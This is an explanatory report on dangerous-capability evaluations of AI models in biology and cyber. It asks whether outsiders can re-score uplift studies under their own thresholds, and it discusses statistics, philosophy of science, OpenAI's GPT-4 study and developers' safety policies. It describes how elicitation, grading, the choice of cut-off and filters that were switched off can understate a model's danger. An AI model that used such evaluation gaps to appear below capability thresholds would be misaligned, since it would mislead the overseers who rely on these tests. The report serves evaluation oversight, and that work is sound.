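# Whether third parties can re-score dangerous-capability evaluations under their own thresholds

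## What a dangerous-capability result is made of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers of a power grid. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run these evaluations before a model is released. They compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of capability that a company policy or a law describes in words and that triggers safeguards or other duties. A company may release a model with ordinary protections if it judges the model to be below the threshold, but may have to add filters, restrict access or delay the release if the model is above it. The company usually publishes its results and conclusion in a model report, also known as a system card or model card.

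How much capability is too much depends partly on facts and partly on how much risk someone will accept, so a health ministry and a software company can read the same results and disagree about what to do. The ministry may then want to apply its own, stricter threshold to tests the company has already run. Whether it can do so depends on how the company constructed the result and how much of it the company published.

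### Three kinds of test

Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. They are quick and cheap, and anyone with the questions can repeat them, but their scores leave much unclear about what a model can do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that on one multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, a model gets the same mark for a correct answer whether it understood the answer, guessed it or eliminated the alternatives.

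Human uplift studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other available tools. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and set both the same work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

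In tests of AI agents, the model works through a task of many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of self-contained cyber tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

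Evaluators also mix these designs. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave benchmark questions to novices with and without LLMs. On a set of virology questions, novices with LLMs scored 27.7% on average and those without scored 5.1%. On many of the benchmarks, the LLMs alone scored higher than the novices using them. The choice of test therefore already affects how dangerous a model looks. LLMs of roughly the same generation gave a large advantage on written questions but no significant advantage in completing the laboratory work that Hong and colleagues set.

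### From scenario to decision

The rest of this report uses an invented test as its running example. The threat scenario is that someone with no laboratory training uses a company's new model to produce a dangerous virus. The company cannot ask volunteers to try this, so it chooses a stand-in task, writing instructions for growing and purifying a harmless virus that infects only bacteria. It recruits 200 people who have never worked in a laboratory and randomly assigns 100 to use the internet alone and 100 to use the internet and the model. Everyone has four hours. The performance of the internet-only group is the baseline, which the company compares with the performance of the group that has the model.

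The assisted group gets an hour of training in how to use the model, then works with a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. These choices are part of elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to try to bring out a model's best performance. With too little elicitation, a capable model can score poorly.

After the test, the company holds 200 sets of instructions and the chat logs. These are the raw results, the records a test produces before anyone summarises them. Two biologists, who do not know which group wrote what, mark each of ten steps in every set as right or wrong. The company calls a set workable if at least nine steps are right. In the internet group, 5 of 100 sets are workable, compared with 17 of 100 in the assisted group. The company's cut-off, the result on this test that it treats as showing that the model has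 reached the capability threshold, is a rise of 15 percentage points. The rise is 12, so the verdict is "not reached", and the company decides to release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a real study of this kind, run by Amazon. In it, 527 people with little scientific training planned simulated attacks in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), using an unreleased model, a search engine, or each in turn. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools the planner had. The team had fixed in advance its decision rule, the full rule that turns test results into a verdict. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and amounted to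 at least 10% of the range of the measure. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. Only the gain in the radiological domain met all these conditions. Amazon changed the model's training and its filters, tested again, and found the model below the cut-offs.

In the same study, experts also judged whether the model's instruction reached the level of a specialist with a doctorate. The team set the cut-off for this second criterion at 10% of the sampled conversations, and all four domains exceeded it, with shares from 19% to 69%. But the team declared uplift only if every criterion was met. A reader who considers expert-level instruction alarming in itself could accept every grade in the study and still reach the opposite verdict in three domains.

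Every step after the raw results depends on the assumptions behind the test that produced them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the main ones: that the evaluators have thought of the relevant threats, that a model which fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate. It argues that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. Anyone who reaches a new verdict from old results relies on the same assumptions. In the invented test, for instance, no choice of cut-off can show whether people who write workable instructions could also follow them at a laboratory bench.

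### A threshold in words and a cut-off in numbers

The invented company's policy might set its capability threshold at "significant help to novices attempting advanced biological work". The word "significant" doesn't imply the number 15, so somebody has to choose it. Real policies leave a similar gap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic on models that "significantly help". Gupta and colleagues settled on 10% for the share of expert-level conversations after discussion with their specialists. That procedure is reasonable, but other specialists might have settled on 5% or 30%.

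Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to settle such questions while designing the test, because a dispute does far more damage once the results are in. They have a point, since an outsider who picks a cut-off after seeing the results can pick whichever one gives the answer they hoped for. But the outsider usually had no say in the company's cut-off, and may have held a different view of acceptable risk before the results came in.

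Experts disagree about the cut-off and also about other numbers in the decision rule, such as the significance level. If the model in the invented test made no difference, a gap as large as 5 against 17 would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). That result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 0.5% level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the 0.5% level for new claims about what AI causes, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they would keep the 5% level and correct only leniently for multiple comparisons. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on a value judgement about which outcomes or errors are worse.

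### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

One common way to state uplift is to subtract the baseline success rate from the assisted one, which gives 17 − 5 = 12 percentage points in the invented test. The other is to divide the assisted rate by the baseline rate, which gives 17 / 5 = 3.4. If the rates were 40% without the model and 52% with it, the difference would still be 12 percentage points, but the ratio would fall to 1.3.

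| Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 52% | 12 points | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If a thousand people attempt the task, the model adds about 120 successes in either row. Someone who wants to know how many more people could do harm should look at this difference. The ratio compares the new risk with today's. Someone who finds today's risk tolerable but would not accept three times as much will want the ratio, and will be alarmed by the first row and fairly calm about the second. A company that sets its cut-off at a 15-point difference would clear the model in both rows.

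The ratio is hard to interpret when the success rate without the model is very low or fairly high. Vaccaro and colleagues, who recommend it as the main measure, note that it becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, and they would treat that as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, one person's success could trigger that flag, since 1 success out of 20 with the model against 0 out of 20 without it is also an infinite ratio. They also offer a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. No group with a baseline above 20% can improve fivefold, since that would take it past 100%. An evaluator who pairs an easy task with a high cut-off ratio therefore guarantees a result below the cut-off.

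The odds ratio, in the last column of the table, causes confusion in real reports. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices improved from about 5% to over 17% with LLMs, and the abstract says that those with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio from their statistical model. The ratio of the two rates is about 3.4.

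*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports UK AISI's finding that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The news site Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, reported this as "almost five times more likely". A ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities when success without the model is very rare. If 40% succeeded without the model, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 76% succeeded with it, which is less than double. Anyone with a threshold of "three times as likely" needs to know the baseline to apply it to the published figure.

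### What an outsider can do with the result

Suppose a scientist at the health ministry reads the invented company's report and doubts the verdict. The simplest change she can make is to move the cut-off. If she would act on a rise of 10 points, the model has reached her threshold, and she needs only the two success rates to work that out.

She could also summarise the same scores differently. If she thinks a novice with seven correct steps out of ten is already worrying, she might compare the average number of correct steps instead of the share of people with nine or more. If she thinks step six is the hard one, she might count only that. Either way, she needs each participant's marks for each step. The choice of summary can matter a good deal. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with LLMs did no better at completing the core sequence, but a larger share of it got through 21 of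 the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Results can also differ between analysts who share the same values. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original conclusion and only 34% came close to the original numbers. If a new summary overturns a verdict, the reason may therefore be mostly the analyst's technical choices rather than her tolerance for risk.

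If she believes the two biologists marked too generously, she needs the 200 sets of instructions so that she can grade them again. Regrading can be simple when the test runs on a computer. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software, explains how to save a model's answers in a log and score them later, without asking the model for new ones. Another AI model often does the marking. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes such a grader as "the measurement instrument", and a different grader may well give the same answers different scores.

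Her last option is to run the test again, which she must do if she thinks four hours was too short, the training in using the model was poor, or the comparison group should have had the AI models already on the market. Reworking the company's records can't show what people would have done under other conditions. Re-scoring can only partly deal with refusals. In one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues gave a score of 0 whenever an LLM working alone refused to answer. With the logs, an outsider could recompute the average without the refusals, but she would need a new run to learn what the LLM would have written had it not refused.

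Re-scoring means reaching a new verdict from existing results by changing the cut-off, the summary or the grading. Running the test again produces new results, and it requires money, access to the model and often months of work. Re-scoring is possible if two people who accept the same results but tolerate different risks can each reach a verdict from what was published. For the invented test, they can if the company published "5 of 100" and "17 of 100", but not if it published only "no significant uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of LLMs on harmful tasks. Four don't include a sample size, four describe the uplift only as not significant, without a figure, and the evaluators released the data for one.

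## Which judgements the evaluator fixes and which others can reopen

The scientist at the health ministry may disagree with any of a dozen choices behind the invented company's verdict. She can reopen a choice if the published record contains enough information to compute the result under her alternative. Otherwise she can only criticise it, as with the four-hour limit.

Whether she can compute the other result depends mostly on what the choice affected. The time limit affected what the participants wrote. The marking scheme affected only how the biologists scored that writing, and the cut-off of 15 points affected only what the company concluded from the scores.

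The table lists eleven such judgements, roughly in the order an evaluator makes them. "Fixed" means the evaluator settled the matter when collecting the data, so only a new test can show what another choice would have given. "Raw results" means an outsider needs the participants' answers, the chat logs or the individual marks to reopen the judgement. "Summary" means she needs only a few totals or test statistics, which would fit into a paragraph of a model report.

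| Judgement | One choice | Another choice | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A novice grows a known virus | A trained biologist alters one | Fixed |
| Who counts as a novice | Nobody with laboratory experience | First-year biology students | Fixed (raw results allow a narrower group) |
| What the control group may use | The internet alone | The internet and older AI models | Fixed |
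| Time limit | Four hours | Two weeks | Fixed (time-stamped work allows a shorter limit) |
| Elicitation | One hour of training | A week of training and extra software tools | Fixed |
| Grading rubric | Each step is right or wrong | Half marks for a nearly correct step | Raw results |
| Weights | All ten steps count equally | Step six counts most | Raw results |
| Refusals and missing data | A blank answer is a failure | Leave blank answers out | Raw results, or the number of blanks in each group |
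| Significance level | 5% | 0.5% | Summary |
| Correction for multiple tests | Adjust for every comparison | Run one test on one main outcome | Summary, or raw results if nobody has reported that outcome |
| Cut-off | A rise of 15 points | A rise of 10 points | Summary |

### Choices about the test itself

The evaluator first chooses a threat scenario, and that choice already involves a view about which harms matter most. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and argues that anyone who measures such a concept builds values into the measurement. "Dangerous capability" is also a thick concept. If the scientist worries less about novices than about trained biologists who might make a known virus worse, she can't use the instructions that 200 novices wrote.

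The control group also can't be changed after the study. The scientist might prefer a group that also had the AI models already on the market, because people will still have those if the company withholds the new one. The new model adds 5 percentage points if 12 people in 100 would have succeeded with an older one, but 11 points if only 6 would have. No participant worked under that condition, so the company's records are consistent with both figures.

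An outsider can often narrow a test's conditions afterwards, but she can't widen them. If the company recorded each participant's education, she can drop everyone who studied biology beyond school and compare the rest. If it saved the participants' written instructions every few minutes, she can score what they had written after two hours. If her scenario is an attacker who already has a growing culture, she can count only the purification steps. However, a smaller group gives a less certain estimate, and a score taken at two hours may not show what people would write under a two-hour limit, because they work differently when they expect to have four.

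Even with the logs of an evaluation, third parties cannot calculate how the model would have scored with better elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a companion paper to *Declare and Justify*, that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Their example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory error in software. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% of the errors at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

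A scientist who suspects weak elicitation can reasonably lower her cut-off to leave a safety margin, but she can learn little from the old results about how large it should be. On CyberSecEval 2, for example, even a margin that allowed for every score doubling would have been far too small.

Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, although a model's answers can change when someone rephrases it. An outsider who has every answer to the original wording still doesn't know how the model would have done with another.

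### Choices about marks and totals

The outsider has more freedom once the answers exist, and Jo and Wilson show how much the result can depend on the weights given to questions. Most AI benchmarks report a plain average, which treats every question as equally informative about ability. Educational testers often use item response theory instead, a statistical method that accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then receive different estimates of ability because they got different questions right. Other methods from the same field are based on which skills a task requires. One rule assumes that a person needs all of the skills to succeed, while another assumes that any one is enough because the problem can be solved in several ways.

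The rule that instructions are workable if nine of the ten steps are right is a compromise between such views. If a single error ruins the virus, the scientist should count only people who got all ten steps right. If an attacker could look up two of the steps in any textbook, she should perhaps ignore those two. She can calculate both results from the step-by-step marks, but not from the totals of 5 and 17.

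The example contains two cut-offs. One applies to each person (nine steps out of ten) and the other to the comparison between the groups (a rise of 15 points). She needs every participant's score to change the first, but only the two groups' success rates to change the second.

Missing answers can matter as much as either cut-off. Suppose that eight of the assisted participants and nobody in the internet group handed in blank pages, and that the company counted the blanks as failures to get its published rise of 12 points. Without the blanks, the assisted rate is 17 out of 92, or 18.5%, and the rise is 13.5 points. If all eight would have succeeded with a little more effort, the rise is 20 points, well above the company's cut-off. The scientist can work out this range if the company states how many blanks each group had, but she can't find out which figure in it is right.

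A third party can easily apply a different significance level when a report gives either the counts or the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large (1.1% in the invented test).

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether the person who runs a test should also deliver a verdict. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their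 scientific work, for example when they choose a significance level. Someone who picks 5% accepts a certain risk of error, and the data don't determine that number.

Rudner's argument fits the verdict in a model report well. A company that reports "threshold not reached" accepts a hypothesis and releases its model because of it. A false "not reached" could contribute to an epidemic, while a false "reached" would lose the company money and deprive its customers of a useful product. The company has to weigh these errors against each other, even if nobody there thinks of it that way.

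In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted that verdicts require values but concluded that scientists should therefore not issue them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the declaration will be wrong for one of them. A standard strict enough for the doctor would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey proposed giving both of them the probability that the vaccine is safe and letting each decide.

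Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, M the harm from releasing such a model, and F the loss from restricting a harmless one. The expected loss is p × M from release and (1 − p) × F from restriction, so restriction is the better choice when p is greater than F / (F + M). A company that considers the two errors equally bad will restrict the model above a probability of 50%. A ministry that considers a missed danger nine times as bad will restrict it above 10%. If the evidence puts the probability at 20%, the company will release the model and the ministry will restrict it, even though they agree about the facts.

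Capability tests suit Jeffrey's proposal in that a model report has many readers besides the company, such as ministries, hospitals and rival developers, and their decisions differ at least as much as the doctor's and the vet's. But the tests don't produce the probability he wanted. The invented company knows that 5 and 17 people succeeded. To work out the probability that the model would help someone cause an epidemic, it would also need estimates of how many people would try and how many of those could do the laboratory work. Jeffrey conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that applying one would be hard in practice.

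An evaluator can report the estimate and its uncertainty. For the invented test, the usual 95% range around the 12-point rise runs from about 3.5 to 20.5. The company's cut-off of 15 lies inside that range, so the data don't rule out a true rise above it. A reader who wants reasonable confidence that the rise is below 15 would reject the company's verdict, even if she accepted every mark.

Rudner anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so must still make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. It also applies to "17 of 100", because the company could write that sentence only after the biologists had decided what counts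 as a correct step.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, generalised this worry. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run similar risks when they choose a method and when they gather, describe and interpret data. If scientists ignore the consequences of such errors, nobody considers them, because public officials can't weigh a risk they never hear about.

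Douglas's main example comes from studies that gave laboratory animals dioxin, a toxic pollutant. *Douglas on choices and values in science*, a set of study notes on her work, describes three groups that examined the same slides of rat liver over 14 years and reported different results because they applied different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard misses some cancers and makes dioxin look safer, and a loose one has the opposite effect.

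The invented company's biologists face the same problem with a vague instruction such as "incubate until ready". Suppose six assisted participants have eight steps clearly right and a ninth that is borderline, and nobody in the internet group is in this position. Marking the borderline steps wrong gives the assisted group 17 successes and a rise of 12 points, while marking them right gives it 23 successes and a rise of 18 points, which is above the cut-off. A ministry that follows Jeffrey's advice and applies its own values to the reported 17 would unknowingly adopt the biologists' caution about false alarms.

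Douglas's argument is strongest for the choices that the evaluator fixes, such as the threat scenario and the time limit, because nobody can remove the evaluator's values from them by recalculating. It is weaker for the grading if the answers are kept, because others can then grade them again. Similarly, later groups could reach their own conclusions about the rats because somebody had kept the slides. Jeffrey's division of labour works best for the significance level and the cut-off between groups, because readers need only a few published numbers to apply their own.

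Later authors have added practical reasons why the division will never be complete. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgements partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An evaluator who has to choose between "low" and "medium" risk must make such a judgement, even if she would rather report a range.

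The values in a verdict needn't belong to anyone now at the company. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021) discusses researchers who apply the 5% significance level because their teachers did. They may never have weighed false alarms against missed effects, but somebody once did, and the convention preserves that person's choice. Magnus adopts the term "value inertia" for this. A ministry that asks a company to defend its significance level may therefore learn that nobody chose it for this purpose, which is a good reason to reopen it and doesn't imply bad faith.

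### Tracing values and declaring assumptions

If evaluators can't keep values out of a result, they can at least let readers trace them. In *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, McKaughan and Elliott (2013) describe two duties that can conflict. Scientists should stick to the facts so that their audience can decide for itself, but some people also expect them to interpret the facts. The article proposes that scientists may use an interpretive frame if the audience can "backtrack" from it to relatively uncontroversial facts and see how the frame relates to its own values.

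When a capability test is reported as showing "no significant uplift", that phrase is a frame, and a reader would want the counts behind it, "5 of 100 and 17 of 100". If she has the necessary records, she can undo the company's choices of significance level, the rule about nine steps and the marking. *Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again*, an article about communication in pandemics, goes somewhat further and asks that everyone have the tools and resources to engage with science in line with their own values. For re-scoring, that would mean usable data and scoring code as well as an honest description.

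Third parties cannot reopen choices that the evaluator fixed when running the test, such as a time limit. For these, the most an evaluator can offer is an account of what it assumed and why. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, with a justification for each, and that independent experts review them. If the experts find the justifications inadequate, the regulator could forbid further development of a high-risk system. They allow an exception where publication would be unsafe, for instance because it would alert attackers to a new method. Jo and Wilson propose a more modest version for benchmarks, an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify the choices that connect a score to a claim about ability.

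From a good list of declared assumptions, the scientist learns that the company allowed four hours because it thought most people would give up after that. She can say why she disagrees, but she still has no success rate for two weeks. She could also receive every chat log and never learn that the company had considered and rejected a longer test. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is useful mainly for the upper half of the table, where new calculations can't help. For the lower half, if a company declares its reasons but withholds its numbers, she can't check its explanation. A later section discusses how much data evaluators can safely release.

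### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and Marcus's objection

An early public dispute over a capability test shows which judgements an outsider can reopen. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time, which made four sets of 25 people.

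Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An outside expert who didn't know which tools a participant had used scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and a second expert checked the scores. OpenAI also measured completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks.

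With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last statement depends on a correction for multiple tests. A researcher who makes many comparisons at the 5% level will probably find a few "significant" results by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of comparisons. OpenAI tested every measure for every task in both groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If it divided by all 50, each had to reach 0.1%, which would take a very large effect with only 25 people on each side. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and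 so made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, based his objection on that footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whichever one seems to work, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI should have combined the accuracy scores and run a single test, and that it had underreported the risk by not doing so, probably by accident.

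Marcus has the better of this argument if the question is whether GPT-4 helps overall. OpenAI's own view of the errors also supports him. It writes that a missed danger is potentially much more costly than a false alarm in this kind of test, and that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. It then used one of those methods, which looks like a case of Magnus's value inertia. (OpenAI did lean the other way in one respect. It used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and so detect it more easily.)

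A government might instead want to know whether the model helps with any single stage, since an attacker who is stuck at one stage gains a lot from help with it. It would then need to test each stage separately and correct for the number of tests. The correction therefore depends on which question the reader thinks matters, and on whether she considers false positives or false negatives worse.

Some of Marcus's further evidence is weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 did so, compared with 1 of 25 without it, which Marcus called a fourfold increase. The rise is 12 percentage points, the same as in the invented test, but with a quarter of the participants. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 35% of the time. Marcus also picked this comparison out of ten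 after seeing the results, a practice that corrections for multiple tests are meant to guard against.

He also observed that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on all five.

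Marcus also complained that OpenAI reported neither its statistical test nor its p-values. That complaint is too broad for the current version of the paper, because the appendix names the tests and has a table of effect sizes and p-values for the analysis of high scores.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also reports that the results would have been significant without the correction. The footnote supports this only for total accuracy, not for each of the separate comparisons.

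Marcus could reopen the correction because OpenAI had disclosed the results without it. He could also have reopened the cut-off of 8 out of 10, which he called arbitrary but accepted for the sake of argument, because OpenAI had published the results for other cut-offs. The results with a cut-off of 7 were much the same as with 8, and at 9 or 10 there were too few high scorers on most tasks to learn anything.

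OpenAI withheld the full tasks and the grading rubric because they could help someone build a weapon. It did disclose that a participant who missed a basic step got no points for the more advanced steps that followed. A critic might prefer to give credit for those later steps, because an attacker could get the basic one from a friend, but no outsider could regrade that way without the answers and the rubric.

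He also couldn't change the conditions of the test. He noted that real attackers might work in groups, take a long time and learn by trial and error, whereas the participants worked alone for at most five hours. OpenAI lists the same limitations, and adds that GPT-4 had no tools such as web browsing. Only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median person took a little over three hours, so a sixth hour would probably have changed little. But we can't infer from this what a team could do in six months. OpenAI also disqualified anyone in the internet group who used another AI model, so nobody can use the data to compare GPT-4 with its rivals.

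OpenAI's choice of models prevents even a simple comparison between the experts and students in its study. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, and the students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. A search for typical refusal phrases found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain might come from their knowledge or from the special version, and no new analysis can separate the two because everyone within each group used the same version.

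Even where Marcus succeeded, he changed the verdict only on whether GPT-4 improved people's answers. If the combined difference is significant, it probably did. That doesn't settle whether a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 is dangerous, and OpenAI itself said it was uncertain how meaningful the increase was. A reader who would act on any reliable improvement can reach her verdict from the footnote, but one who would act only if the model helped people past a particular obstacle cannot, because she doesn't know which steps account for the 0.88 points.

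## How developers use uplift thresholds to decide

OpenAI admitted that it didn't know whether the gains in its GPT-4 study were dangerous. But a developer with a model to release has to decide whether such gains are dangerous, because its own safety policy makes the model's protections depend on the answer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must move a model up a level if the model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company hasn't established that the model is sufficiently far below it. At ASL-2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and guards against opportunistic theft. At ASL-3, it adds classifiers, separate AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block help with weapons.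 It also applies more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without its filters.

These protections work only where the company switches them on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that contractors had used Anthropic's models without the biological classifiers for 11 months, and that the company's review led it to downgrade its February verdict.

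A developer can also restrict who gets the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detect risky work in biology or cybersecurity, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks those classifiers, and only a few vetted partners can use it. Anthropic released its next model in the same two forms, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

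Developers promise least about pausing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, so outsiders can't predict what a bad test result would lead to. Anthropic, which used to promise more, said in February 2026 that it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one (The Indian Express, *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*). If a scientist at the health ministry overturned a verdict, the change would therefore probably affect filters and access more than whether the model exists.

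### The wording of the thresholds

The table paraphrases the main thresholds and quotes the words in each that have no number attached. Anthropic's thresholds come from the June 2026 system card. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biological thresholds come from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compiled its members' wording as of May 2025. The cyber thresholds come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

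| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Undefined words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Let a well-resourced team develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists | "functionally substitute", "primary barrier" |
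| OpenAI High, biology | Help novices to create known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human | "highly dangerous" |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Help an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties | "significantly assist", "substantial increase" |
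| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole operations against defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack, with almost no human direction | "many", "hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm | "sufficient uplift", "severe scale" |

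Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Amazon uses the term "material uplift". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as significant, which makes companies hard to compare.

Outside reviewers have been harsher. Stelling and colleagues gave each of the twelve policies less than 25% of the available marks for defining a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. Anterola and colleagues describe the thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. They tried to replace the verbal thresholds with an amount of expected harm and produced illustrative figures for cyber attacks, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to support a number.

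Developers also measure uplift from different starting points. As of May 2025, OpenAI's thresholds compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's with whatever was publicly available at the time of the comparison. The starting point can matter more than the adjective used to describe the uplift. Suppose that each new generation of models raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points. If a developer compares each generation with the tools of the day, it will measure 5 points every time and no generation will look alarming, but if it compares them all with a fixed year, it will measure 20 points by the fourth generation.

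The two cyber policies also set different kinds of threshold. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. This could happen without either company misreading its results.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

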